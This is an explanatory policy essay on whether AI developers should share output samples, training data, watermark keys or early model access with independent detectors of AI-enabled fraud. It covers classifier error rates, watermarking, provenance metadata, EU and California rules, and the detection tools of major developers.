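# Should frontier AI developers share training data and outputs with independent misuse detectors?

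## What could be shared, and how a detector uses it

Misuse detection means finding AI-generated text, images, audio and video that people use for fraud, abuse or deception. Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable models, do some of this work inside their own services. Independent detectors do much of the rest. These are security firms, university groups and public bodies that build tools for banks, newsrooms and social platforms. They encounter fakes already in circulation, usually without a label. A developer can generate as many examples as it likes with its own models, and it knows they are all synthetic. Whether developers should share some of that material, with whom and on what terms, is an unsettled question of AI policy.

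Reuters reported in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) that fraudsters had stolen €95 million from Fideuram, Intesa's private banking arm. According to two people familiar with the matter, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. He then got a phone call in which the fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. The chairman ordered a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram then noticed irregularities, and authorities in three countries helped recover about €53 million.

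Suppose a recording of such a call reaches a bank's fraud team in time to stop the payment, and the team needs to know whether the voice is synthetic. If it is, the company whose model made it has the best examples for building a detector, and may also have a record of the clip and of the customer who ordered it. Comparing the voice with a stored voiceprint of the real person would not settle the question. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a voiceprint system set to wrongly accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. Clones from three freely available programs got past it in 43% to 83% of attempts.

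### How a classifier works

Detectors usually use a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort synthetic items from genuine ones. Hong and colleagues built one for speech using a typical procedure. They took 20 minutes of genuine speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers in a public collection of recordings, and had the three cloning programs produce another 20 minutes per speaker. A large network that had already processed 436,000 hours of speech in many languages turned each clip into a set of numerical features, and a second network turned the features into a score. During training, the network repeatedly scores some clips, and the software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. The researchers used 30 speakers for training, ten for tuning and ten for the final test, so that memorising the training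 speakers' voices would not be enough to classify the test clips correctly.

Someone has to choose a threshold score above which a clip counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also raises the false positive rate, the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. The classifier's equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers with fakes from the same three programs, but 24.84% on fakes from eight newer speech systems that were not in its training data.

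Hong and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to rely on narrow traces that the three programs leave in the sound spectrum, such as small breaks in phase. Newer systems produce natural rhythm and breathing and leave different traces. *TwinShift* (2025), a benchmark, describes classifiers that memorise cues tied to particular generators, speakers or processing steps, and whose performance collapses when a new synthesis method removes those cues. The thirtyfold gap is somewhat uncertain because the test on unseen systems had only 326 clips. The same classifier also did fairly well on two English test sets from 2021, with equal error rates of 3.48% and 4.59%, even though it had trained only on Mandarin. The fakes in those sets came from older systems, so the classifier seems to struggle less with unfamiliar generators in general than with recent ones.

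Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares a dozen of them on 33 generators, none of which appeared in the paper's training data. One method, FOX, reached 99.7% accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and much-studied model, but 76.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. No classifier did better than 76.4% on GPT-Image-2. Fakes that circulate in the news are also hard to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news outlets, fact-checkers and social posts. For 37% of them, at least three quarters of the classifiers tested labeled the image real.

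A serious counterexample is the classifier in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). It was trained on the output of a single generator but still scored above 95% on every benchmark of unseen generators and of images from the wild, where most rival methods scored between 46% and 75%. If designs like this also work on the newest commercial models, and if something similar works for speech, fresh samples from developers will be less useful.

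More samples are not always the solution. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Detectors Fail* that large training sets still leave gaps because ordinary use of a generator yields only part of what it can produce. They make small changes to the generator's internal representations, collect the unusual images that result and refine the classifier on the ones it gets wrong. Some improvements also require no help from developers. When Hong and colleagues added background noise to their clips, the equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on artificially degraded audio reduced it to 2.55%.

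### Watermarks and provenance metadata

A classifier infers an item's origin from unintended traces left by the generator. Reading watermarks and provenance metadata, which are added deliberately, is a different operation with different errors.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an encoder that alters an image or sound too slightly for people to notice and a matching decoder that later recovers the signal, often an identifying number that points to a fuller record. In text, the signal can be in the choice of words. OpenAI explains that these choices form a pattern across a passage that software can look for, even after some editing.

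Provenance metadata is attached to the file. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the software that makes or edits a file writes and cryptographically signs a short statement of how it did so. The statement includes a code computed from the content, so any later change to the content or the statement can be detected. A valid signature shows who signed and that nothing has changed since. Young and colleagues stress that it does not show that the content is true, and that signatures made on a personal computer deserve less trust because its owner can tamper with the signing software.

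A watermark is more likely to survive than metadata, which anyone can strip from a file and which a screenshot doesn't preserve. But OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says signed metadata produces no false positives, whereas even a low error rate in a text watermark produces many false flags across a large volume of text. Metadata can't help with the bank's phone call, because a call transmits sound and not a file. A watermark has to survive the transmission. *CRAW* (2026), which proposes a sturdier audio watermark, notes that speech on calls is routinely compressed and stripped of noise before delivery. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tests a mark designed for smartphone calls and reports that it withstands common distortions, but that aggressive compression can weaken it substantially.

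Both marks also depend on the generator's maker to add them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, need not add any mark, and a fraudster who runs one can switch the marking off. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a voice is real. For that reason Young and colleagues, who otherwise prefer signed provenance, see classifiers as the main defence against misuse of open models. They guess that good proprietary classifiers reach about 95% accuracy on images and video from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and they call fake audio a harder problem.

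### What a developer could hand over

The least sensitive thing a developer can offer is a detection API, a service that reports whether a submitted item came from the developer's own generators without giving away data or keys. In 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to test a classifier for images from its DALL·E 3 model. In 2026 it previewed a public checking tool that instead looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. A detector can send suspicious items to such a service and add the answers to its own evidence. However, the answers cover only one company's products. The 2024 classifier flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models, so after a negative result the bank's team would still not know whether another company's model had made the image. Young and colleagues advise developers to limit the number of queries, admit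 only trusted partners and return a label without a numerical confidence score, which would help an attacker adjust a fake until it passed.

A developer can also generate output samples specifically for a detector, which can train its classifier on them and hold some back to measure how often its tool fails on that generator. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* describes such an arrangement between the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and Reality Defender, a detection firm in New York. Reality Defender received more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of its training set. A detector can get some samples without the developer's help by paying for a public service or downloading an open model. Pindrop, another detection firm, reports in its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that its training data covers over 500 speech engines, up from 120 a year earlier. If a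 generator is already on the market, samples from its developer mostly save the detector money and add volume and variety.

Pre-release access lets a detector use a generator before the public has it, which no subscription can replace. Hong and colleagues write that new speech architectures appear monthly, while retraining a classifier takes months or years. A detector that starts early could have its update ready on launch day. The ElevenLabs arrangement covers future models as well as existing ones. Working access also lets the detector generate speech in the accents, languages and emotional tones that its customers hear from fraudsters, and pass genuine recordings through the generator. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that rebuilding audio with a diffusion model, a common type of generator, gave the most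 useful hard examples, and that training on them cut the average error on unfamiliar fakes. The probing method of Cao and colleagues would require more than ordinary access because it uses the model's internals.

A developer could share hashes or full logs of what customers actually made. A hash is a short code computed from a file. If the developer keeps the hashes of its outputs, a detector can compute the hash of a suspicious clip and look for a match, and neither side has to show the other the content. Exact hashes stop matching after the smallest change to a file. "Soft" hashes tolerate minor edits, but two unrelated files can share one, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. They consider the method useful for manual investigation but unsuitable for high-confidence verification. A voice recording that has passed through a phone line and picked up background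 noise may not match at all. Full logs would give a detector the scripts and voices that fraudsters chose, which laboratory samples can only imitate, but they would also contain the words of a great many innocent customers.

Account-level abuse signals are facts about users, such as payment details, sign-up patterns, which voices an account has cloned, and which requests the developer refused. They add little to a classifier that analyzes audio, but they are useful for linking cases. If one account made the voices used in five frauds at four banks, the developer may be the only party able to see the connection, and a timely warning could reach the sixth target before the fraudster calls.

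A detector with the watermark keys could run the decoder on its own machines and check live calls without sending customers' voices to the developer. Young and colleagues call a watermark "restricted" when selected parties hold a licence for the decoder. The keys are highly sensitive because one leak could expose every item that carries the mark, and in some designs the secret used to read a watermark would also help someone forge or remove it.

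The last candidate is the data on which the developer trained the generator. "Training data" can also mean the examples used to train a classifier, which are mainly generator outputs, alongside genuine material for contrast. A voice generator's own training set consists largely of recordings of real people. A classifier would use those recordings as examples of genuine speech, which a detector can find in many other places, starting with its clients' calls. The experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests one narrower use, which is training a classifier to tell real and cloned versions of the same person apart. The programs cloned each voice from the same public collection that supplied the classifier's genuine examples, but this took only 20 minutes of speech per speaker, far less than the full corpus behind a commercial model. Sharing "training data" with detectors therefore makes good sense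 if the phrase means output samples, but the benefit of sharing the generator's own training set is much less clear, and that set is the most sensitive material on the list.

### What the error rates mean for a bank

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it flags a call, because genuine calls vastly outnumber synthetic ones. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 calls are synthetic, and a call detector has the rates OpenAI gave for its 2024 image classifier, which were about 98% for detection and about 0.5% for false positives. The detector would catch 980 of the synthetic calls but also flag 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine ones, so about 16% of its 5,975 flags would be right.

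| Detection rate | False positive rate | Synthetic calls caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5% | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 980 | 999 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the false positive rate. False alarms come from genuine calls, and the bank has plenty of those while the developer has few or none. The developer's samples can still help indirectly. If they help a classifier separate fake calls from genuine ones more cleanly, the fraud team can raise its threshold without missing more fakes. Fakes from an unfamiliar generator are harder to separate. At the 24.84% equal error rate that Hong and colleagues measured on unseen systems, the same million calls would produce about 248,000 false alarms. A bank would instead set a stricter threshold and miss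 many more of the fakes.

One synthetic call in a thousand is a realistic starting point, though a dated one. Pindrop, which sells detection tools, flagged 0.12% of contact-centre calls in early 2024 as synthetic or replayed. It also reports a figure of 0.33% for synthetic voices alone, in one place for the last quarter of 2024 and in another for the whole year. At that rate, the first classifier's flags would be right about 39% of the time. The 0.12% figure also suggests that commercial tools can have a low false-positive rate, since a tool that flags only 0.12% of all calls cannot be wrongly flagging 0.5% of the genuine ones. It doesn't show how many fakes the tool missed. These numbers are also changing quickly. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud among its customers rose by 1,210% during 2025.

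Even when a detector correctly flags a voice as synthetic, the call may not be fraudulent. People with disabilities use synthetic voices, some callers use AI to translate, and medical practices use AI agents to call insurers about routine matters. Conversely, most phone fraud has not involved a synthetic voice. In Pindrop's data for 2024, synthetic and replayed voices together accounted for 0.90% of confirmed fraud cases.

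## What developers already share, by choice and by law

Since 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required generative AI companies to make their output detectable. Partly as a result, a bank's fraud team can now upload a recording of a suspicious call to OpenAI's website and check whether it carries OpenAI's watermark. The team can't run a similar check for every voice generator on the market, and neither law requires AI companies to give the team, or the firm that built its detection software, examples for training a detector.

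### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

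The article does not specify who must be able to do the detecting or with what tool. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, drafted it. Signing is voluntary, and according to the Commission's page of the same name, the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. But the Commission says signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess those measures separately.

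By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company that supplied Reality Defender with synthetic speech, is not on the list. Article 50 still applies to its products in the EU, but the company has not committed to offering the kind of detection service the Code describes.

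Signatories must generally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The Code exempts very short text and requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words (a token is a word or part of one). Many scam messages are shorter than that, probably including WhatsApp messages like the one that began the Fideuram fraud.

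The marks should also survive ordinary handling. For audio, the Code's examples include compression, noise removal, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again, which is close to what happens to a cloned voice on a phone call. But this requirement also applies only as far as technically feasible, and audio watermarks still don't reliably survive aggressive compression.

### Who can check for marks, and how often

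Each signatory must offer a way to detect every kind of mark it uses. It can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector. A bank could use the software or specification to check calls on its own machines, but to use an online service it would usually have to send customers' voices to the developer.

Detection must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the service is costly to run. Every signatory must still give free access, with no limit on the number of requests, to regulators and the police, journalists and fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools, universities and research institutes, and civil society groups. "Trusted flaggers", bodies with official status under EU law for reporting illegal content to online platforms, must get the same access.

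Banks and commercial detection firms are not on that list. They can use the public service, and the Code includes "third-party integrators" among those who should be able to verify content, but they have no right to unlimited requests. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to use rate limits as a defence against attackers who might use a detector's answers to refine their fakes. Such limits could prevent a bank from screening a million calls, even if they don't affect a journalist checking one video.

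Signatories can restrict text-watermark detection to verified experts because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. These experts include the groups that get unlimited access, but here the Code lists those groups only as examples of users with a legitimate need, so a commercial detection company could argue that it also qualifies. Signatories must lift the restriction once more reliable methods become the state of the art.

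The service must show whether its result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can also download a digitally signed record of the result, with a hash of the submitted file and the time of the check. A fraud team could use this record to explain later why it stopped a payment. The developer must delete the submitted content immediately after the check and generally can't use it for anything else. This protects the bank's customers, but it also means a checking service won't normally build up a collection of the fakes that people encounter.

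### Content without marks

The Code's detection duties concern marks and do little for content that has lost them. Signatories may add what the Code calls forensic detection, which recognises output from their own system or underlying model after someone has stripped the marks. This measure is purely voluntary, since the Code uses "may" for optional measures and "will" for those that signatories must follow. Independent detectors build classifiers that do similar work, though usually across many companies' generators.

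Bontcheva and colleagues explain that forensic methods were not mature enough to meet the quality requirements of Article 50 when the Code appeared. This seems reasonable given the error rates that independent tests have found on recent generators. Companies that offer a forensic tool anyway can limit it to verified experts. They can also keep logs or fingerprints of their output to recognise it later, but this is optional too, and the Code restricts what they may record.

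Open-weight models are even harder to cover. The Code encourages their makers to build watermarking into the model itself, which would help honest companies that build products on top. It bars signatories from distributing tools designed to defeat the marks and requires commercial services to forbid customers from tampering with metadata. Open-source developers need only advise against tampering as good practice in their documentation, which a fraudster who has downloaded the model can ignore.

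### One check for many companies

Anyone with a suspicious file currently has to ask one developer after another whether it carries their watermark. Metadata is easier, since C2PA is a shared standard that any compatible tool can read. For watermarks, the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- A standard method of access, so that a single tool can send a query to the relevant companies' detectors and interpret the replies.
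- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content, which shows which company's detector to use.
- A joint detection service, run by a consortium that any signatory can join.
- Another arrangement that makes detection comparably interoperable.

A joint service would probably be most convenient for a bank, because one upload could cover every member. A signpost would save needless queries as long as it remains readable, but anything the public can read is also easier for an attacker to find. The Code therefore requires safeguards against misuse and a design that doesn't weaken the other watermarks. Companies can choose different solutions, so they may introduce a few shared systems in February rather than one.

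### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each company must provide a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio file. The requirement doesn't cover text. The tool must accept both uploaded files and links, and it must have an API so that other software can use it.

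The tool must report any "system provenance data" it finds, such as which system made the file. It must not reveal personal provenance data, meaning information that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. A bank might therefore learn which company's model generated a caller's voice, but not which user generated it. The user's identity would help investigators more, but disclosing it to anyone who uploads a clip would also expose people who used the service lawfully.

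California's Act requires the tool to be open to the public, though a company can reasonably limit access to prevent or respond to demonstrable risks to its system's security or integrity. Unlike the EU Code, which guarantees unlimited requests to specified groups, the Act does not guarantee them to any group. A company that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

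Early compliance was poor. After both laws took effect, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that appeared to meet California's traffic threshold, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Midjourney. Seven did not seem to have a dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that identified all the images from its own generator. A company can recognise its own images much more easily than images from other generators, because it chose the watermark, holds the key and built the tool to read it. Some of the missing detectors may have appeared since, as the EU deadline for older systems had not yet passed.

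### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

Of the three, OpenAI has the most open service for images and audio. The public checking tool it previewed in May 2026 and its use of Google's SynthID watermark both covered only images at first. On 31 July, two days before the laws took effect, OpenAI extended both to audio and added an API, as it reports in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

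According to the documentation for that API, OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a detector sends one image or one audio clip of up to 60 seconds and receives "detected" or "not_detected" for each type of mark. The reply may also include the model and the time of generation, but it contains no confidence score, consistent with the advice in Microsoft's study. For images, the reply can identify another company as the issuer of a C2PA label. For audio, the API checks only for OpenAI's SynthID marks, even though Google developed the technology.

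OpenAI applies strict rate limits and considers requests for higher limits case by case. Its documentation lists no automatic exemption for the newsrooms, researchers and police forces that the Code guarantees unlimited checks. OpenAI also tells users not to infer a prompt, account or individual creator from a result. It warns that a negative result doesn't rule out an OpenAI model as the source, since the watermark may have degraded or the file may come from an older model.

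Text is more restricted. In October OpenAI introduced a watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it applies to eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. A fraudster writing scam messages through the API would have no reason to opt in. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%.

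If a fact-checker submitted 1,000 such passages, 100 of them watermarked, the detector would find 80 of the watermarked ones and wrongly flag nine others, so about 90% of its flags would be right. If the writers had changed a quarter of the words, it would find only 17, and with the same nine false alarms, about 65% of its flags would be right. These error rates are a fairly good reason to keep the tool from someone like a teacher who might treat one flag as proof of cheating, but a weaker reason to refuse a detection firm that would combine the result with other evidence.

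In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and it is opening the detector to researchers first. According to its API documentation, text checks are available only to approved organisations, including AI research and academic institutions. If OpenAI approved only research bodies, it would not meet the Code, which also gives journalists, fact-checkers and law enforcement a right to access.

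Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model repeatedly chooses the next word from a list of plausible candidates. When several would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and", it normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead, but the result still looks random to a reader. Someone with the key can work out which words the watermark would have favoured, compare them with the actual text, and estimate the probability that Claude was involved.

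The method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, and it needs a reasonable number of free word choices. Short passages, computer code and sentences with only one correct ending offer few of them. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, there may be too little of its own wording to detect. But if it translates a person's article, every word is Claude's choice, so the translation carries the mark even though the ideas are the author's. A positive result is therefore of little use in judging whether the text is deceptive.

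Only someone with Anthropic's key can read the watermark. Anthropic says that companies such as Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, don't have the key and must look for typical AI phrasing instead. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, watermark detection is in private preview for the kinds of organisations listed in the Code and for selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output. Others can register their interest, and Anthropic plans to expand access. The public can already use a free checker for the C2PA metadata that Claude attaches to supported files.

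In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a web portal that looks for the watermark in images, audio, video and text made with Google's models. Early testers got access first, while journalists, other media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. Later that year, Google also let users of its Gemini app upload an image and ask whether it came from Google's AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has released its text-watermarking method as open-source software. Other developers can use that software to mark and check their own text, but reading Gemini's watermark also requires Google's keys.

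The public still has few ways to check whether text is AI-generated. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026), published on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended, quotes Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI computer scientist who proposed an early version of this kind of watermark in 2022. Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

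### No duty to hand over samples or training data

Nothing in Article 50, the Code or California's Act requires a developer to give output samples or training data to an independent detector. The closest provision in the Code is optional and encourages signatories to help create reference datasets for testing detection methods. A dataset for testing would normally be much smaller than one for training. The table compares the rules with the main things a developer could share.

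| What a developer could share | EU Code of Practice | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about its own marks | Required, though text checks can be limited to experts | Required for images, video and audio |
| A tool for unmarked content | Optional | Not required |
| Output samples | Not required; help with reference datasets encouraged | Not required |
| Pre-release access for detectors | Not required | Not required |
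| Watermark keys | Not required; publishing a detector specification is one option | Not required |
| The generator's training data | Not required | Not required |

Public authorities have somewhat stronger rights. A signatory must give the national bodies that enforce the AI Act its compliance documents and access to its marking and detection tools if they make a reasoned request. A signatory that stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for example because it goes out of business, must make the detector available to those bodies so that they can still check old content. Neither provision extends to university laboratories or detection firms.

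Other laws require developers to describe their training data, but a detector can't train a classifier on those descriptions. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in training, and a separate California law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets.

A detection firm could build a training set by submitting suspicious clips to the checking services and keeping those that test positive as labelled examples of synthetic speech. Rate limits would slow this, and the sample would be skewed because it would contain only clips whose watermarks had survived, the clips for which the bank least needs a classifier. The firm also couldn't treat the negatives as genuine speech, because some would be fakes from other generators or fakes that had lost their watermarks.

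Samples bought from a public service have a similar weakness now that more services add watermarks. A classifier trained on marked audio might learn to recognise the watermark and then fail on fakes from which someone has removed it. The AI developer can avoid this by generating samples without the mark, but it has no legal duty to do so. For now, anyone building a detector has to negotiate for such samples, or for access to a model before launch, as Reality Defender did with ElevenLabs.

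## Three positions on sharing

No law makes developers give samples to detectors, so each company decides for itself, and it gets conflicting advice. Some people think developers should share samples and early access with outsiders. Others think developers should answer questions about suspicious items but keep the data to themselves. A third group thinks such partnerships do little against a determined fraudster, so banks and governments shouldn't count on them. People who hold these views have mostly written about watermarks, detection tools or regulation rather than sharing with detection firms, so their positions on sharing are partly inferred.

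### Developers should share

The academic case starts with *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), whose twelve authors include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need to know whether a machine produced something, because they judge it differently if so. A teacher wants to know how much a student has learned, and a content moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass campaign.
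2. Nobody can rely on the people who spread AI-made content to label it, even where the law requires a label.
3. As generators improve, tools that examine only the content will find fewer differences between synthetic and genuine items.
4. A reliable detector therefore needs help from the generator's side, such as a watermark or a record of everything the model has produced.
5. Only the organisation that builds the generator can provide that help.

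They conclude that a developer should have to demonstrate a reliable detection tool before releasing a model to the public, and then offer the tool for free. The duty would fall on the fairly small number of companies that build the underlying models, not on the makers of the many products that run on them. In an earlier report they argued that people have a general right to know what a machine made. Here they rely on a narrower claim, that people have specific needs for the information which justify the cost to the producer, as with food labelling.

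A sequel, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), says the proposal helped shape new rules in Europe and the United States. Article 50 of the EU AI Act resembles the proposal, although the Act doesn't make a model's release depend on a demonstration.

However, the 2023 proposal would by itself let a developer answer outsiders' queries without sharing its data. In one of the methods that Knott and colleagues favour, the developer keeps a private log of everything its model generates, and the detection tool works like a plagiarism checker, searching the log for close matches to whatever a user submits. This seems to survive paraphrasing better than a watermark does, but nobody outside the company sees the log, and detection firms get no samples from it.

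The proposal by Knott and colleagues comes closer to sharing in two places. First, users would need one tool that queries the detectors for all the common generators and combines the replies. Knott and colleagues suggest that a commercial company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the developers themselves could run it. Second, they say that any detector must be tested on AI-made and human-made content that it didn't see in training, but they don't specify who should test it. An outside body would need fresh output from the model before launch, because the developer must demonstrate the detector before releasing the model.

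In the sequel, Knott and colleagues go a little further. They want governments to fund detection research in universities and industry, and regulators to focus on large providers that don't offer "all possible support for detection tools". Read broadly, that phrase could include output samples. They add that researchers should perhaps keep some results out of public venues, where attackers could use them.

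The third premise makes it hard to extend the argument to samples. If tools that examine only the content are bound to get worse, giving their makers more content to train on is unlikely to help much. A supporter of sharing can accept that developers are responsible for detection but has to doubt that these tools are bound to get worse. The 2024 paper partly supports this doubt. It says that reliable detectors are likely to appear from time to time even without developers' help, and gives the example of tools that recognise images from Stable Diffusion.

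Detection firms and the voice companies that work with them are more optimistic. In *Expanding Audio Detection with ElevenLabs*, Reality Defender co-founder Shahriyari calls collaboration across the industry "the only way" to deal with AI-made content used as a weapon. Reality Defender wants more data-sharing partnerships with leading developers. ElevenLabs describes the partnership as a way to use its own models and methods to make Reality Defender's tools more accurate. Aleksandra Pedraszewska, its head of AI safety, said that working with other companies, academics and policymakers on detection was "a key pillar" of its safety work, and hoped the new safeguards would deter people from misusing its products. Both companies have a commercial interest in the deal, since Reality Defender gets training data that its rivals may lack and ElevenLabs can point to the partnership when critics ask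 what it does about fraud. Neither announcement gives error rates from before and after the sharing began.

These announcements describe the benefits of sharing more than they argue for a duty to share. One argument for a duty is that the developer creates the risk, so a company that earns money from a voice-cloning service should help pay for catching its misuse. Otherwise the cost falls on banks and their customers. Knott and colleagues instead base the duty on what the developer is able to do. A duty based on ability covers only what nobody else can provide, such as access to an unreleased model or samples without the watermark, while a duty based on creating the risk might also cover the ordinary samples that a detection firm could buy for itself.

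A related argument is that the developer knows its generator best. It can label every sample with certainty, produce speech in any voice and language the model supports, and tell a detector's builders what will change in the next version. This is a strong argument for sharing with someone, but the developer could get the same benefits by building the classifier itself. The case for sharing with outsiders also depends on the premise that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of how well its safeguards work.

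*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) gives the best support for that premise. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, some users objected that the watermark would damage code and secretly identify them. Some said it was easy to remove, and others said it was impossible. Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality, identified nobody and survived light editing. The paper sorts these claims by what it would take to check them.

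Anthropic's statement that the text contains no hidden characters holds up, and anyone can check it. People outside the company can't check the watermark's effect on quality, because that requires text from the same model with the watermark on and off, and customers ordinarily get only the watermarked version. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested Google's open-source version of the method on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices. On code, one model lost three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss, while the detector did little better than chance. These results mostly agree with what Anthropic says, but they can't show how Anthropic configured its own system.

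Whether a watermark identifies users is even harder to check. If a company gave each customer a different watermark key, it could trace a text by trying the keys until one matched, and the text would look the same from the outside. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key holds any information about users. Only an audit of how the company assigns its keys could confirm this, so at present neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case. Researchers face a similar problem with OpenAI, whose text detector isn't public. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) examines the statistical guarantees of ten watermarking methods and uses a version of OpenAI's detector rebuilt from a technical report.

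Nemecek and colleagues ask for the release of matched outputs, disclosure of how companies configure their watermarks, accredited audits, a shared test procedure and detection that works across companies. They don't ask developers to supply training data to detection firms. But matched outputs are output samples, so checking a developer's claims requires some sharing even if nobody trains a classifier on them. The amount would be small, so this is the least demanding version of the first position. It is also the best supported on the evidence so far.

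### Developers should answer queries and keep the data

OpenAI and Anthropic take this position mainly through their conduct. Both mark their output and check for the marks on request. Their published explanations neither discuss giving output samples to detection firms nor rule it out. The companies say they prefer marks mainly for their reliability.

Anthropic considers reading a watermark fundamentally different from looking for typical AI phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". People use that word too, and may pick up more of these habits as they read more AI-written text.

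A simple kind of watermark shows why reading a mark can be more reliable. At each step, a key selects part of the vocabulary as favoured words, and the model leans towards them. If the model chooses favoured words 60% of the time, it will average 240 in a passage with 400 free choices. If a person who doesn't know the key uses favoured words half of the time, they will average 200 and reach 240 by chance in fewer than one passage in 20,000. With only 50 free choices, the model would average 30, which the person would reach about one time in ten. Anthropic's watermark differs in detail.

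The developer can calculate a watermark's false positive rate from its design. The maker of a classifier has to measure the rate on genuine material, and it may change when people start writing or recording in ways the test didn't include. The developer's calculation still depends on assumptions, such as the independence of the key's choices in different contexts, and outsiders have good reason to want to test those assumptions.

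OpenAI's experience gives some support to preferring marks over classifiers. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI built a classifier for AI-written text and shelved it in 2023 because of its low accuracy. OpenAI could generate as much ChatGPT text as it liked, so a shortage of samples from its own model can't have been the main problem. A detection firm given some of the same text might not have done much better. But the technology was young, and OpenAI's 2024 image classifier caught about 98% of images from the company's own model. The preference for marks is therefore better founded for text than for images, and the text result is weak evidence about voices.

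The other main reason is security, which Microsoft's researchers discuss more explicitly than OpenAI or Anthropic. Young and colleagues want developers to limit queries and withhold scores so that attackers can't use a detector's answers to improve their fakes. They also warn that a detector becomes easier to fool once its methods are public, and they want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before anyone opens a watermark reader to the public.

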